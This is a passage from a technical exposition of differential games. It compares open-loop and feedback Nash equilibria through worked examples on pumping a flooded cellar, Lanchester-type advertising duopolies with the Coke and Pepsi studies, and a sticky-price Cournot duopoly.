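| Feedback | 0.577 | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.144 | 0.577 |
| Open-loop | 0.707 | 0.243 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.530 |
| Joint optimum | 1 | 0.135 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

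Even with fixed plans, the neighbours pump too little, because each ignores the damage to the other. They pump even less when they can react to the water's depth. If one neighbour leaves some water, the other, whose rule is to pump more when the water is deeper, does part of the first neighbour's work. Both therefore have a reason to hold back, and the cellar drains more slowly.

The costates measure the effect. At the start, an extra unit of depth costs a neighbour 1.41 if the other follows a fixed plan, but only 1.15 if the other follows the rule.

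The number 1.41 also illustrates Lambertini's warning about shadow prices. If the cellar had been slightly deeper at the start, each neighbour's open-loop equilibrium cost would have risen at a rate of only 1.06, because the other would have planned to pump more.

Başar and Zhu (2011) measure such losses in two ways in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*. The *price of anarchy* compares equilibrium with cooperation, and the *price of information* compares equilibria that differ in what the players know. In the cellar, feedback play costs 15% more than cooperation and 9% more than fixed plans.

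Starr and Ho found the same ranking in a game with two stages and two choices per stage. Fixed plans led to costs of 3 and 2, whereas rules led to costs of 4 and 4.

They also noticed that small adjustments near an equilibrium hardly affect the player who makes them but can greatly affect the others. If one neighbour raises the coefficient from 0.577 to 0.6, that neighbour's own cost rises by 0.04% while the other's falls by 1.9%.

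### How to check a solution

The derivation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations started from an equilibrium and assumed smooth value functions. A *verification theorem* goes from the equations to an equilibrium. Suppose smooth functions $V_i$ satisfy the equations and end conditions, and some rules achieve the maximum in each equation and produce a well-defined path. Then these rules are a Nash equilibrium from every state and date, and $V_i$ is what player $i$ earns.

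The proof is short. Fix the rival's rule and let player $i$ do anything at all. The equation implies

$$e^{-rt}F_i + \frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-rt}V_i\right) \le 0,$$

with equality if player $i$ follows the rule. Adding this up over time shows that no alternative can earn more than $V_i$ at the start.

In the cellar, we can calculate exactly what a deviation costs. If Player 2 follows the feedback rule and Player 1 pumps in any way that eventually empties the cellar, completing the square gives

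$$J_1 = 0.577 + \int_0^\infty (u_1 + 0.577x)^2\,dt .$$

The integral is zero only if Player 1 follows the rule too.

A game with no final date has no end condition, so another condition is needed to rule out false solutions. For example, $-0.577x^2$ also satisfies the cellar's equation, but it cannot be the value because costs are never negative. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear-quadratic games without a final date, the algebraic version of the equations is necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium in linear rules. The result allows for random disturbances that grow with the state and with the players' efforts.

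### When something unexpected happens

An equilibrium is *time consistent* if continuing with the same strategies remains an equilibrium at every later date, provided that everything has gone as expected. It is *subgame perfect* if continuing with them is an equilibrium from every possible state and date, as in a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

The open-loop equilibrium in the cellar example is time consistent. If the neighbours made new plans after one unit of time, when the depth is 0.243, they would choose the rest of their original plans.

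But it is not subgame perfect. Suppose a pipe bursts at that moment and the depth jumps back to 1. The rest of the plans would remove only another 0.243, leaving 0.757 in the cellar for ever. Under the feedback rules, the players would start again from a depth of 1. The verification theorem covers every state, so the equilibria it confirms are subgame perfect.

### Threats and the number of equilibria

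Three works from 1971 claimed that linear-quadratic games have only linear equilibria. Başar refuted this in 1974 with a two-step game in which a player who remembers the past can use that memory to make threats.

Two players again want to bring $x$ down to zero. Both act in the first step, with efforts $u_0$ and $v_0$, and only Player 1 acts in the second:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_0 + v_0, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + u_1 .$$

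Player 1's cost is $x_2^2 + u_0^2 + u_1^2$ and Player 2's is $x_2^2 + v_0^2$. In the second step, Player 1's best choice is always $u_1 = -x_1/2$. But suppose Player 1 announces the rule

$$u_1 = -\tfrac12 x_1 + p\left(x_1^2 - \bar x_1^2\right),$$

where $\bar x_1$ is the value that $x_1$ takes in equilibrium and $p$ is positive. The extra term is zero as long as Player 2 does what is expected. If Player 2 does less in the first step, Player 1 does less in the second, and the final $x_2$ is worse for both.

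Every such $p$ gives a different equilibrium. Starting from $x_0 = 1$, the costs are 0.245 for Player 1 and 0.102 for Player 2 when $p = 0$. When $p = 100$, they are 0.006 and 0.746, so the threat has shifted almost all the work to Player 2. (The slides' formula for Player 1's cost omits the first effort, so it gives lower figures.)

These threats are not credible, because Player 1 would regret carrying them out. Only the equilibrium with $p=0$ is subgame perfect.

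Başar also eliminated the other equilibria by adding a little random noise to the state at every step. Player 2 might then trigger the punishment by accident, and Player 1 would sometimes have to carry it out. Only rules that depend on the current state remain, and as the noise shrinks to zero they give a single equilibrium. Reinhard Selten submitted a similar idea for games in general a month after Başar submitted his.

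Even with noise, players can make threats they would be willing to carry out. Suppose the neighbours agree to pump at the joint optimum, $k=1$, and each threatens to return permanently to $k=0.577$ if the other cheats. The threat in this *trigger strategy* is credible because the feedback rules are an equilibrium from any depth.

A neighbour who could rely on the other to keep pumping at $k=1$ would cheat by cutting back to 0.414. This would reduce the cheat's cost from 0.5 to 0.414 and raise the other's to 0.707. If the other notices and reacts at once, the cheat's cost is 0.577, which is higher than the 0.5 under the agreement. If the reaction takes time, the agreement holds as long as the delay is shorter than about 0.22 units of time. In that time, the agreed pumping removes about a third of the water.

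The same threat can support many other agreements. For example, one neighbour could pump at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, with costs of 0.453 and 0.553. Both are better off than without an agreement, and the theory does not determine which agreement they will reach.

Starr and Ho give an example in which an agreement can benefit both players only if the game is repeated. In a single round, each player's cost at the equilibrium is 4. The alternatives are costs of 0 and 5, 5 and 0, or 9 and 9, and none of these is better for both. Over two rounds, each player's total cost is 8 at the equilibrium, but only 5 if they take turns at 0 and 5. However, the player whose cost was 0 in the first round must then accept a cost of 5 in the second, when breaking the agreement would reduce it to 4. The other player cannot punish this because there is no third round.

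### Equations that magnify small errors

Even without threats, feedback equilibria can be hard to compute. According to Bressan, the equations are ill-posed because of the way they pass small disturbances from one player's value function to the other's.

A simple game shows how this happens. Let $x$ be a point in the plane that either player can push in any direction, with an effort cost of $\tfrac12|u_i|^2$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the gradients of the two value functions, which point in the direction where each player's cost rises fastest. Now add a tiny ripple to the final costs, with wavelength $\ell$ in the direction of a unit vector $\xi$, and work backwards from the end for a time $\tau$. If $p_1\cdot\xi$ and $p_2\cdot\xi$ have the same sign, the ripple does not grow exponentially. If they have opposite signs, it can grow by a factor of

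$$\exp\left(\frac{2\pi\tau}{\ell}\sqrt{-(p_1\cdot\xi)(p_2\cdot\xi)}\right).$$

With a square root of 1 and a wavelength of 0.01, a ripple grows by a factor of about $10^{27}$ in a tenth of a unit of time. Finer ripples grow even faster, so a finer grid makes the calculation worse.

With one state variable, this happens only if the players want to move the state in opposite directions. The neighbours both want less water, so their equations do not have this problem. With two or more state variables, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, there is a direction in which one player gains and the other loses. Linear-quadratic games avoid the problem because quadratic value functions cannot contain ripples.

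For nonlinear games, then, there is no general guarantee that a feedback equilibrium exists, and Rincón-Zapatero assumes one throughout. Recent existence results rely on special structure. In *Nash Equilibria of Noncooperative/Mixed Differential Games with Density Constraints in Infinite Dimensions*, Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) study several markets with infinitely many firms each, where demand changes over time in response to output. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, exactly one equilibrium exists and it changes little when the data change a little. However, the mix of output levels in each market stays fixed for a whole interval, so the firms cannot react continuously.

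Starr found in 1969 that the efficient algorithms for problems with one decision-maker did not readily extend to games. Di and Lamperski (2019), in *Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, extend two of them to games in discrete time. Their methods start from a guessed path, approximate the game around it with quadratic functions, solve this simpler game backwards in time and repeat with the improved path. Close to a solution, each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The methods produce an open-loop equilibrium and rules that approximate a feedback equilibrium, but only near the equilibrium path.

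### Games in which reactions make no difference

In some games the open-loop and feedback solutions are the same, so the modeller can avoid solving the harder feedback equations. This happens if the players' best rules don't depend on the state, because the reaction term is then zero.

Suppose that damage in the cellar is proportional to the depth instead of its square, and that the neighbours care only about the period up to a date $T$. Each minimises the integral of $x + u_i^2$. An extra centimetre of water now does the same damage at any depth, so the costate is the time left, $T - t$, and each neighbour pumps at the rate $(T-t)/2$ as long as there is water left. Because this rate does not depend on the depth, leaving more water no longer makes the other neighbour pump more. Both still pump only half as much as under the joint optimum, because each ignores the other's damage.

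The same is true of any game in which the state enters the payoffs and the equation of motion linearly and never multiplies a control. The value functions are then linear in the state, with slopes that depend only on time.

Jennifer Reinganum described another class in 1982, in which the players' strategies depend only on the time left. A research race is an example. Let $y$ be the probability that nobody has made the discovery yet, and let each firm's effort $u_i$ be its chance of success per unit of time. With a prize $P$ and a research cost of $cu_i^2$,

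$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -(u_1+u_2)\,y, \qquad F_i = y\left(Pu_i - cu_i^2\right).$$

If we try $V_i = k_i(t)\,y$, then $y$ multiplies every term in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and cancels. The best effort is $(P-k_i)/(2c)$, which does not depend on $y$, so firms that are still racing can ignore how likely it was that the race would be over by now.

Dockner, Feichtinger and Jorgensen (1985), in *Tractable Classes of Nonzero-Sum Open-Loop Nash Differential Games*, identify further games whose open-loop equilibria can be found explicitly or from a diagram. They use conditions on the players' Hamiltonians, one of which is that the state separates from the controls. *Identification of classes of differential games for which the open loop is a degenerate feedback Nash equilibrium* deals with games in which the open-loop equilibrium is also a feedback equilibrium. "Degenerate" means that the feedback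 rule does not use the state.

These classes are convenient, but they are poor tests of whether reactions matter, because a modeller who chooses linear damage to get an easy solution has already assumed that they don't.

### One optimiser in place of several

Some games have the same solution as a problem with a single decision-maker. The cellar is one of them. Suppose a manager controls both pumps and minimises

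$$\int_0^\infty \left(q x^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\right)dt .$$

The best effort coefficient for each pump is $\sqrt{q/2}$. A manager who counts the damage to both neighbours has $q=2$ and chooses the joint optimum. A manager who counts the damage only once has $q=1$ and reproduces the open-loop equilibrium. The feedback equilibrium corresponds to $q=2/3$, as though the manager counted only two-thirds of the damage to one neighbour.

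Rincón-Zapatero studies when the equilibrium between firms that extract a non-renewable resource is also the best policy for a single decision-maker. If the firms are identical, there is always a monopolist whose best policy matches their feedback equilibrium. But this fictitious monopolist may need a different payoff, discount rate or even equation for how the stock runs down. For open-loop equilibria, the equation for the stock can stay the same. If the firms differ and each also cares about how much the other consumes, in some cases no single decision-maker would behave as they do.

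Di and Lamperski discuss a related shortcut for *potential games*, in which a single function describes how each player's payoff changes when that player slightly changes their own action. Methods designed for one decision-maker often work for these games, but few games have such a function.

### Working out payoffs from behaviour

So far we have assumed that the payoffs are known, but in practice often only the players' behaviour is known. Solving an *inverse game* means finding which payoffs would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

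Günther and colleagues infer players' cost weights from recorded play in linear-quadratic games. They first use least squares to estimate each player's rule from the recorded states and controls. The equilibrium conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, so they can use linear algebra to find every set of weights that fits those rules.

There are many such sets. Suppose we see both neighbours pumping at 0.577 times the depth, and that each may also be bothered by the other's pump, perhaps because of the noise. Give each of them the cost

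$$\int_0^\infty \left(q x^2 + u_i^2 + w u_j^2\right)dt .$$

The feedback conditions then require only that $q + w/3 = 1$. The original neighbours, with $q=1$ and $w=0$, fit the data perfectly. So do neighbours with $q=0.5$ and $w=1.5$, who mind the water half as much but dislike each other's pumping.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases, but changing the rules of the game could. If both neighbours had to commit to fixed plans, the effort coefficient would be $\sqrt{q/2}$. The original neighbours would raise it to 0.707, while those bothered by the noise would lower it to 0.5.

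## Two firms advertising for market share

Marketing researchers took their standard model of rival advertisers from the mathematics of battle. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester described two forces of sizes $x_1$ and $x_2$ firing at each other with the equations

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -c_1 x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -c_2 x_1 .$$

This is Isaacs's war of attrition with no new production and every weapon aimed at the enemy's weapons. The quantity $c_2x_1^2 - c_1x_2^2$ stays constant, so numbers matter more than the quality of each soldier. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, 600 of the larger force survive.

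After the Second World War, people who had analysed military operations offered their methods to business. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1950) hoped that executives in industry and merchandising would find the book as useful as military readers had found its earlier, classified edition. By 1957 George Kimball was working for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little and was less confident. He wrote in *Some Industrial Applications of Military Operations Research Methods* (1957) that analysts like himself had assumed military and business problems were similar enough to share methods, but "it is not entirely obvious that this has been the case". His main concern was that armies and firms measure success differently.

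Even so, Kimball introduced Lanchester's equations into the study of advertising, according to *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research* (Huang, Leng and Liang, 2012), a survey of more than 160 publications. His concern also proved justified. A model of war can treat destroying enemy weapons as an end in itself, but a firm may spend more on winning a rival's customers than those customers are worth.

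### Sales that grow with advertising and fade without it

Two of Kimball's colleagues published a model of a single advertiser in the next issue of the same journal. Vidale and Wolfe (1957), in *An Operations-Research Study of Sales Response to Advertising*, based it on controlled experiments with many products and several media. If $S$ is the rate of sales and $u$ the spending on advertising, then

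$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \rho u\,\frac{M-S}{M} - \delta S .$$

The *saturation level* $M$ is the most the firm could sell. The *response constant* $\rho$ is the increase in sales per euro of advertising when nobody is buying yet. As sales approach $M$, more of the advertising reaches people who already buy, so it has less effect. The *decay constant* $\delta$ is the rate at which customers stop buying.

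For example, let $M$ be 100 million euros a year, $\rho = 5$ and $\delta = 0.25$. Spending 5 million a year holds sales at 50 million, because the campaign adds 12.5 million a year and decay removes the same amount. Doubling the budget raises sales only to 67 million. If the firm stops advertising when sales are 50 million, they are still 39 million after one year.

*Some Recent Contributions to the Lanchester Theory of Combat* adds a similar decay term to the combat equations to represent operational losses, with a different rate for each side.

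### Customers who switch between two firms

With two firms, let $x$ be the market share of Firm 1 and $1-x$ that of Firm 2. The *Lanchester advertising model* is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b_1u_1(1-x) - b_2u_2x .$$

Firm 1's advertising effort is $u_1$, and $b_1$ measures how effective it is. The product $b_1u_1$ is the rate at which Firm 2's customers switch to Firm 1. It is multiplied by $1-x$ because only Firm 2's customers can switch in that direction. The last term describes customers switching from Firm 1 to Firm 2 in the same way.

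Suppose the two firms start with equal shares, with $b_1u_1 = 0.3$ and $b_2u_2 = 0.2$ per year. Firm 1 gains 15 percentage points a year and loses 10. Its share settles at

$$x = \frac{b_1u_1}{b_1u_1+b_2u_2} = 60\%,$$

which is its share of all effective advertising.

The customers a firm loses join its rival, unlike soldiers lost in battle. A firm also loses customers more slowly when it has fewer left, which isn't true of an army's losses in the combat equations. If Firm 2 keeps its advertising constant, Firm 1 faces the Vidale-Wolfe equation, with $b_2u_2$ as the decay rate.

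The model assumes that the market has a fixed size, that customers leave a firm only because of its rival's advertising, and that a firm cannot use advertising to keep its existing customers.

James Case, who had extended Isaacs's results to several players in 1967, turned this model into a differential game in a 1979 book. Each firm earns a constant margin on its share and pays a cost proportional to $u_i^2$. According to Cuevas Núñez's *Analysis of the dynamics of duopoly models under state feedback advertising policies* (2017), Case found explicit feedback strategies only for firms that do not discount the future. A firm's best effort is proportional to its rival's share, so each Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation contains squares of the shares, and no simple value function satisfies these equations with discounting.

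### A version that can be solved exactly

Suresh Sethi had proposed a model of a single advertiser in which effort is multiplied by the square root of the untapped market. Gerhard Sorger used the same device for two firms in *Competitive dynamic advertising. A modification of the Case game* (1989):

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1\sqrt{1-x} - u_2\sqrt{x}.$$

Suppose the whole market yields a gross margin of 3.2 million euros a year, effort $u_i$ costs $u_i^2$ million a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. Firm 1 maximises

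$$J_1 = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.1t}\left(3.2x - u_1^2\right)dt,$$

and Firm 2 maximises the same expression with $1-x$ and $u_2$. Firm 1's Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is

$$0.1V_1 = \max_{u_1}\left\{3.2x - u_1^2 + V_1'\left(u_1\sqrt{1-x} - u_2\sqrt x\right)\right\}.$$

The best effort is $u_1 = \tfrac12V_1'\sqrt{1-x}$. Firm 2's is $u_2 = -\tfrac12V_2'\sqrt x$, which is positive because Firm 2 loses when $x$ rises. Putting both back in gives

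$$0.1V_1 = 3.2x + \tfrac14(V_1')^2(1-x) + \tfrac12V_1'V_2'\,x .$$

The square roots have disappeared. If the slopes $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ are constant, every term is linear in $x$, so we try $V_1 = a + bx$ and $V_2 = a + b(1-x)$:

$$0.1a + 0.1bx = 3.2x + \tfrac14b^2(1-x) - \tfrac12b^2x .$$

The constant terms and the terms in $x$ must match separately:

$$0.1a = \tfrac14b^2, \qquad 0.1b = 3.2 - \tfrac34b^2 .$$

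The positive solution is $b = 2$, which gives $a = 10$. (The negative one would make customers a burden.) So

$$V_1 = 10+2x, \qquad u_1 = \sqrt{1-x}, \qquad u_2 = \sqrt x .$$

The share then follows $dx/dt = 1-2x$ and converges to one half from any starting value. An 80% share falls to 54% in one year, much faster than in most real markets, but the example uses numbers that make the algebra easy.

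At equal shares, each firm earns a margin of 1.6 million a year and spends 0.5 million on advertising, so each is worth $1.1/0.1 = 11$ million. If neither advertised, each would be worth 16 million.

The firms would do even worse if they had to follow fixed plans. In that case, the open-loop conditions give an effort of $1.216\sqrt{1-x}$ along the equilibrium path.

| With equal shares | Advertising per firm, millions a year | Value of each firm, millions |
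|---|---|---|
| Neither advertises | 0 | 16 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.50 | 11 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.74 | 8.6 |

If Firm 1 gains share, Firm 2 advertises harder and wins some of it back. Share is therefore worth less to each firm when its rival can react, with a costate of 2 under feedback compared with 2.43 under fixed plans. The firms advertise less as a result, which helps them because they tend to advertise too much. Reactions hurt the neighbours with the flooded cellar because they were doing too little.

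Prasad and Sethi's version, which Huang and colleagues describe, adds random disturbances and customers who switch for reasons other than advertising. The disturbances add a term proportional to $V_1''$ to the equation, but the value function is a straight line, so this term is zero and the equilibrium rules do not change. *Certainty Equivalence* extends this kind of result to a wider class of games, including some in which the players dislike risk.

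Both firms are better off if some customers switch regardless of advertising, because each firm then spends less on winning customers who may soon leave. If half of each firm's customers switched this way every year, each firm would spend about 0.27 million a year on advertising instead of 0.5 million and would be worth 13.3 million.

### Why the smaller firm spends more

In this equilibrium, each firm's annual spending in millions equals its rival's market share, written as a fraction. A firm with 80% of the market spends 0.2 million a year and its rival spends 0.8 million. Together they always spend 1 million a year, or 31% of the total margin.

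This follows from the assumptions. An extra percentage point of share is worth 20,000 euros to either firm, whatever its size. But the large firm's advertising can only reach the few customers it does not already have, while most of the market is open to the small firm. The model also assumes that the large firm cannot spend money on keeping customers, and that the small firm can pay for a campaign that costs more than its margin. In the example, the firm with 20% earns 0.64 million before advertising, so it runs at a loss at first.

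The smaller firm can gain from the advertising competition. Suppose a government banned advertising and market shares then stayed fixed. A firm with share $x$ would be worth $32x$ million, compared with $10+2x$ million in the equilibrium, so firms with less than a third of the market would oppose the ban. The value of a firm with 20% would fall from 10.4 to 6.4 million, while its rival's value would rise from 11.6 to 25.6 million.

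Without the square root, the smaller firm need not spend more. In Case's game without discounting, the equations contain a constant for each firm, which is its long-run profit per year. Cuevas Núñez notes that these constants are arbitrary, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Take two identical firms in a market with a total margin of 100 a year, where Firm 1 currently has 60%. Solving the equations for two values of the constant gives:

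| Long-run profit of each firm | Firm 1's advertising now | Firm 2's advertising now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| 45 | 2.7 | 12.9 |

Both rows describe the same firms in the same market. The leader spends about 70% more than its rival in one equilibrium and about a fifth as much in the other. The theory therefore makes no general prediction about whether leaders or followers advertise more.

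### Coca-Cola and Pepsi

The cola market seems well suited to the Lanchester model because it has two dominant firms and large advertising budgets. Chintagunta and Vilcassim (1992), in *An empirical investigation of advertising strategies in a dynamic duopoly*, studied Coke and Pepsi from 1968 to 1981. They took effort to be the square root of spending and estimated how effective each firm's advertising was from

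$$x_{t+1}-x_t = \beta_1\sqrt{u_{1,t+1}}\,(1-x_t) - \beta_2\sqrt{u_{2,t+1}}\;x_t ,$$

where $u_i$ is now money spent rather than effort. They chose the two coefficients that made the errors in this equation as small as possible, by ordinary least squares. They then worked out how much each firm should have spent in a feedback equilibrium, in an open-loop equilibrium, and as a single optimiser who knew the rival's spending, and compared these three policies.

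Gary Erickson's *Empirical Analysis of Closed-Loop Duopoly Advertising Strategies* (1992) turned the comparison into a formal statistical test. It estimated the market's response and the firms' spending rules as a system of simultaneous equations. Feedback strategies explained the advertising of Coke and Pepsi better than open-loop strategies did. Erickson also estimated a more general model for the brewers Anheuser-Busch and Miller. Under the estimated rules, spending did not always rise or always fall with market share, which fits the variety of equilibria in the table above.

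In *Closed-loop advertising strategies in a duopoly* (1997), Gila Fruchter and Shlomo Kalish used cola data from 1968 to 1984 to illustrate a rule that a manager could apply. The firm calculates an open-loop plan, then adjusts its spending in proportion to the square of the rival's actual share. If the plan assumed that the rival would have 50% and it actually has 60%, the firm should spend $(0.6/0.5)^2 = 1.44$ times the planned amount. Huang and colleagues report that this rule came closer to actual practice than the open-loop plan.

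But the rule is not a feedback equilibrium in the sense used so far, although Fruchter and Kalish present a proof that it is a Nash equilibrium. The costate equation behind it leaves out the rival's reaction. For two identical firms with equal shares, a total margin of 2.2 million, $b_1=b_2=1$, a cost of $u_i^2$ and a discount rate of 0.1, their method gives $u_1 = 1-x$ and $u_2 = x$, and each firm is worth 8.5 million. If Firm 1 reduces its effort to $0.8(1-x)$ while Firm 2 keeps to its rule, Firm 1's value rises to 8.65 million. Firm 2 advertises less as Firm 1 shrinks, so Firm 1 loses less by cutting back than the method assumes. A good fit for this rule is evidence that the firms adjusted their budgets to market shares, but not that they had reached an equilibrium.

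All these studies assumed that each firm cares only about its own profit. Fruchter, Erickson and Kalish (2001) relaxed this assumption with a more general objective that also allows for conservative, punitive and predatory advertising. Two parameters determine which motive applies. When they applied the model to the cola market, they found evidence of a punitive motive.

### What a good fit leaves open

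In Sorger's game, it is hard to infer a firm's motive from its advertising spending. Suppose each firm maximises its own profit minus a quarter of its rival's. With a total margin of 3.2 million, both follow the advertising rule $u_i = 1.17\sqrt{1-x_i}$, where $x_i$ is the firm's own share. Two firms that care only about their own profits follow the same rule if the margin is 4.34 million, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from data on shares and advertising alone. An analyst who misestimates the margin or the effect of advertising could wrongly conclude that a firm wants to harm its rival.

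The result in favour of feedback strategies has a similar limitation. The tests compared feedback equilibria only with open-loop equilibria, so they could reject fixed plans without ruling out simple rules of thumb. A company that sets its advertising budget at a fixed percentage of sales, for example, also reacts to its market share, but without solving any game. Erickson later studied breakfast cereals with a model in which firms anticipate how rivals will respond to changes in market share. Huang and colleagues report that this model also explained advertising better than open-loop strategies did.

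The arbitrary constants in Case's solution are another problem. Estimating them from the data gives the feedback model flexibility that the open-loop model lacks, but fixing them in advance can have odd consequences. For example, the feedback formula that Cuevas Núñez reproduces from Chintagunta and Vilcassim amounts to setting both constants to zero, which implies that two equally effective firms with equal shares should spend their entire gross margin on advertising.

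Profits may also change too little to show whether a firm is optimising. Chintagunta examined this possibility, known as the *flat maximum principle*, using pharmaceutical industry data in *Investigating the sensitivity of equilibrium profits to advertising dynamics and competitive effects* (1993). If Firm 1 in Sorger's game raises its effort to $1.2\sqrt{1-x}$, it spends 44% more at any given share. Starting from equal shares, its own value falls by only 1.7%, from 11 to 10.8 million, but its rival's falls by 17%. Firm 1's managers might never notice the mistake, and an outsider could take it for aggression.

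Another problem with the least-squares estimates is that they treat advertising spending as determined outside the market, whereas in a feedback equilibrium it depends on market share. The estimated effect of advertising on share can therefore include the effect of share on advertising.

Researchers have also used other models to explain the same data. In *A Note on Feedback Sequential Equilibria in a Lanchester Model*, Breton, Jarrar and Zaccour let one cola firm move first in each period and compared the result with the Nash equilibria. Wang and Wu added Vidale-Wolfe decay to the Lanchester equation in *A duopolistic model of dynamic competitive advertising* (2001), and their model forecast market shares more accurately than the original. Coke and Pepsi also compete on price, and Golan, Karp and Perloff estimated price and advertising strategies together in *Estimating Coke and Pepsi's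 Price and Advertising Strategies* (1998).

Huang and colleagues think comparisons with data greatly help ensure that the models are mostly consistent with reality. But the cola studies are only evidence that the firms did not fix their advertising plans years in advance. They do not show which equilibrium, if any, the firms were playing.

### More firms and growing markets

With $n$ firms, each one tries to win customers from all the others and from people who do not yet buy. Fletcher and Howell (2015), in *Dynamic Modeling of Nontargeted and Targeted Advertising Strategies in an Oligopoly*, also let customers cancel. Firm $k$'s share follows

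$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = b_ku_k(1-x_k) - x_k\sum_{j\ne k}b_ju_j - c_kx_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is its cancellation rate. If three firms each have $b_ku_k = 0.3$ and a cancellation rate of 0.1, each ends up with 30% of the market and 10% remains uncommitted. Without cancellation, the uncommitted group would shrink by 59% a year until nobody was left.

Fletcher and Howell also study firms that can tell uncommitted people from a rival's customers and advertise to each group separately. This version could apply to a political campaign that must divide a fixed budget between undecided voters and the opponent's supporters. It quickly becomes unwieldy, and they derive its feedback rules only for two firms. Their proof for untargeted advertising uses Fruchter and Kalish's technique, so the doubt about the missing reaction applies to that proof too.

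Sorger's square root keeps some larger games solvable. Erickson used it in *Advertising competition in a dynamic oligopoly with multiple brands* (2009) to derive feedback strategies for firms that each sell several brands, and applied them to three soft-drink companies with five main brands. In this model advertising attracts only untapped customers, so firms compete to reach them first rather than to take customers from each other.

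Huang and colleagues describe a result by Mesak and Darrat about the timing of advertising in the many-firm Lanchester model. If each extra euro of advertising has less effect than the one before, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium in which every firm advertises at an even rate in the long run. This result does not support *pulsing*, the common practice of alternating bursts of advertising with pauses. Pulsing can be profitable when small budgets have almost no effect and somewhat larger ones have a large effect, as other studies in the survey find for a single firm.

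When the market can grow, firms also have a reason to advertise too little. Bass and colleagues distinguish *brand advertising*, which takes customers from a rival, from *generic advertising*, which brings new customers into the market. If a firm receives only half of the new demand its generic campaign creates, it gains only half as much as the industry does. The two firms may therefore spend too much on brand advertising and too little on generic advertising.

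### Setting prices as well

In 2012 Huang and colleagues found no Lanchester model in which firms also chose prices. In later models, a firm's price affects how quickly it wins and loses customers.

Pricing entered earlier through the Vidale-Wolfe model. Krishnamoorthy, Prasad and Sethi studied two firms selling a durable product that each customer buys once. If $S_i$ is the number of units firm $i$ has sold so far and $p_i$ its price,

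$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = b_iu_iD_i(p_i)\sqrt{M-S_1-S_2},$$

where $D_i$ falls as the price rises. With a constant production cost and an advertising cost of $u_i^2$, each firm's value function is proportional to the number of people who have not bought yet. An unsold customer is then worth the same amount at every stage, so the firm never has a reason to change its price. Its advertising budget shrinks in proportion to the remaining market. The neat division, with price constant and advertising doing all the adjusting, comes from the square root and would not hold in general.

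### Memory, private information and very large markets

If advertising keeps working for months, the state must include the recent history of spending as well as each firm's market share. That history is a curve rather than a few numbers, and solving a game with such a state is usually hopeless when there are many separate firms.

Święch and Wessels (2026), in *Mean Field Games in Hilbert Spaces with Degenerate Diffusion*, consider markets with so many firms that none can affect the market alone. In a *mean field game*, each firm responds to the distribution of all firms' states instead of to particular rivals. One equation gives a typical firm's value for a given distribution, and another gives the distribution that results when every firm acts on that value. Święch and Wessels prove that, under fairly strong assumptions, these equations have exactly one solution, and they apply the result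 to advertising with memory. Because the model leaves out rivals' reactions to any one firm, it suits a market with thousands of small sellers better than the cola market.

Advertising can also influence what a rival believes. In Issah and Pramanik's *Bayesian Signaling and Entry Decisions under Uncertain Market Conditions* (2026), an established firm knows whether it is strong or weak, but a potential competitor does not. A weak firm may spend heavily to look strong. The competitor updates its estimate as it watches the market, and enters only if demand is high enough to justify an unrecoverable entry cost. When demand falls far enough, entry becomes less of a threat, so a weak firm stops spending to look strong and reveals its weakness by raising its prices.

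Issah and Pramanik compare the model with the revenues of two American energy companies, Enterprise Products Partners and Targa Resources, from 2010 to 2024. They find the same broad patterns in both, such as recovery after bad years. But many models of fluctuating demand would produce these patterns, and revenue figures do not directly show either company's advertising or beliefs.

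## Two firms whose market price adjusts slowly

Two firms that sell an identical product compete through how much they produce, because extra output from either lowers the price both receive. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this rivalry in 1838 by assuming that both firms choose their output once, at the same time.

Suppose a total output of $Q$ thousand crates a year sells for $110 - Q$ euros a crate, and producing $q$ thousand crates costs a firm $10q + q^2/2$ thousand euros. In the *Cournot equilibrium*, each firm's output maximises its profit given the other's output. Each firm produces 25 thousand crates and the price is 60 euros. If the firms ignored their effect on the price, each would produce 33.3 thousand and the price would be 43.3 euros. If they colluded to maximise their joint profit, each would produce 20 thousand and the price would be 70 euros.

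### A price that lags behind supply

In Cournot's model the price responds to output at once. In 1978 Simaan and Takayama turned it into a state variable that takes time to respond, and Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, analysed the resulting differential game:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,(a - q_1 - q_2 - p), \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[(p-c)\,q_i - \tfrac12 q_i^2\right]dt .$$

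In the example, $a = 110$ and $c = 10$. The speed $s$ determines how fast the price approaches the level that current output would eventually produce.

Fershtman and Kamien explain the delay by saying that buyers' desire for the product depends on their past consumption, especially recent consumption. People who have eaten strawberries all month will pay less for another crate, but one large delivery doesn't change their appetite much. In *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, Cellini and Lambertini (2004) instead cite menu costs, the expense of changing a price. This explanation fits the equation less well, because a firm that pays for every price change would make a few large changes rather than adjust continuously.

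### The two steady states

Let $\lambda$ be the costate, the worth to a firm of a price one euro higher. The firm's best output is

$$q = p - c - s\lambda .$$

A firm that ignored its effect on the price would produce $p-c$. The term $s\lambda$ is how much less a firm produces to keep the price up.

Now let $\beta$ be the number of extra units the rival produces when the price is one euro higher. In a steady state, the costate equation gives

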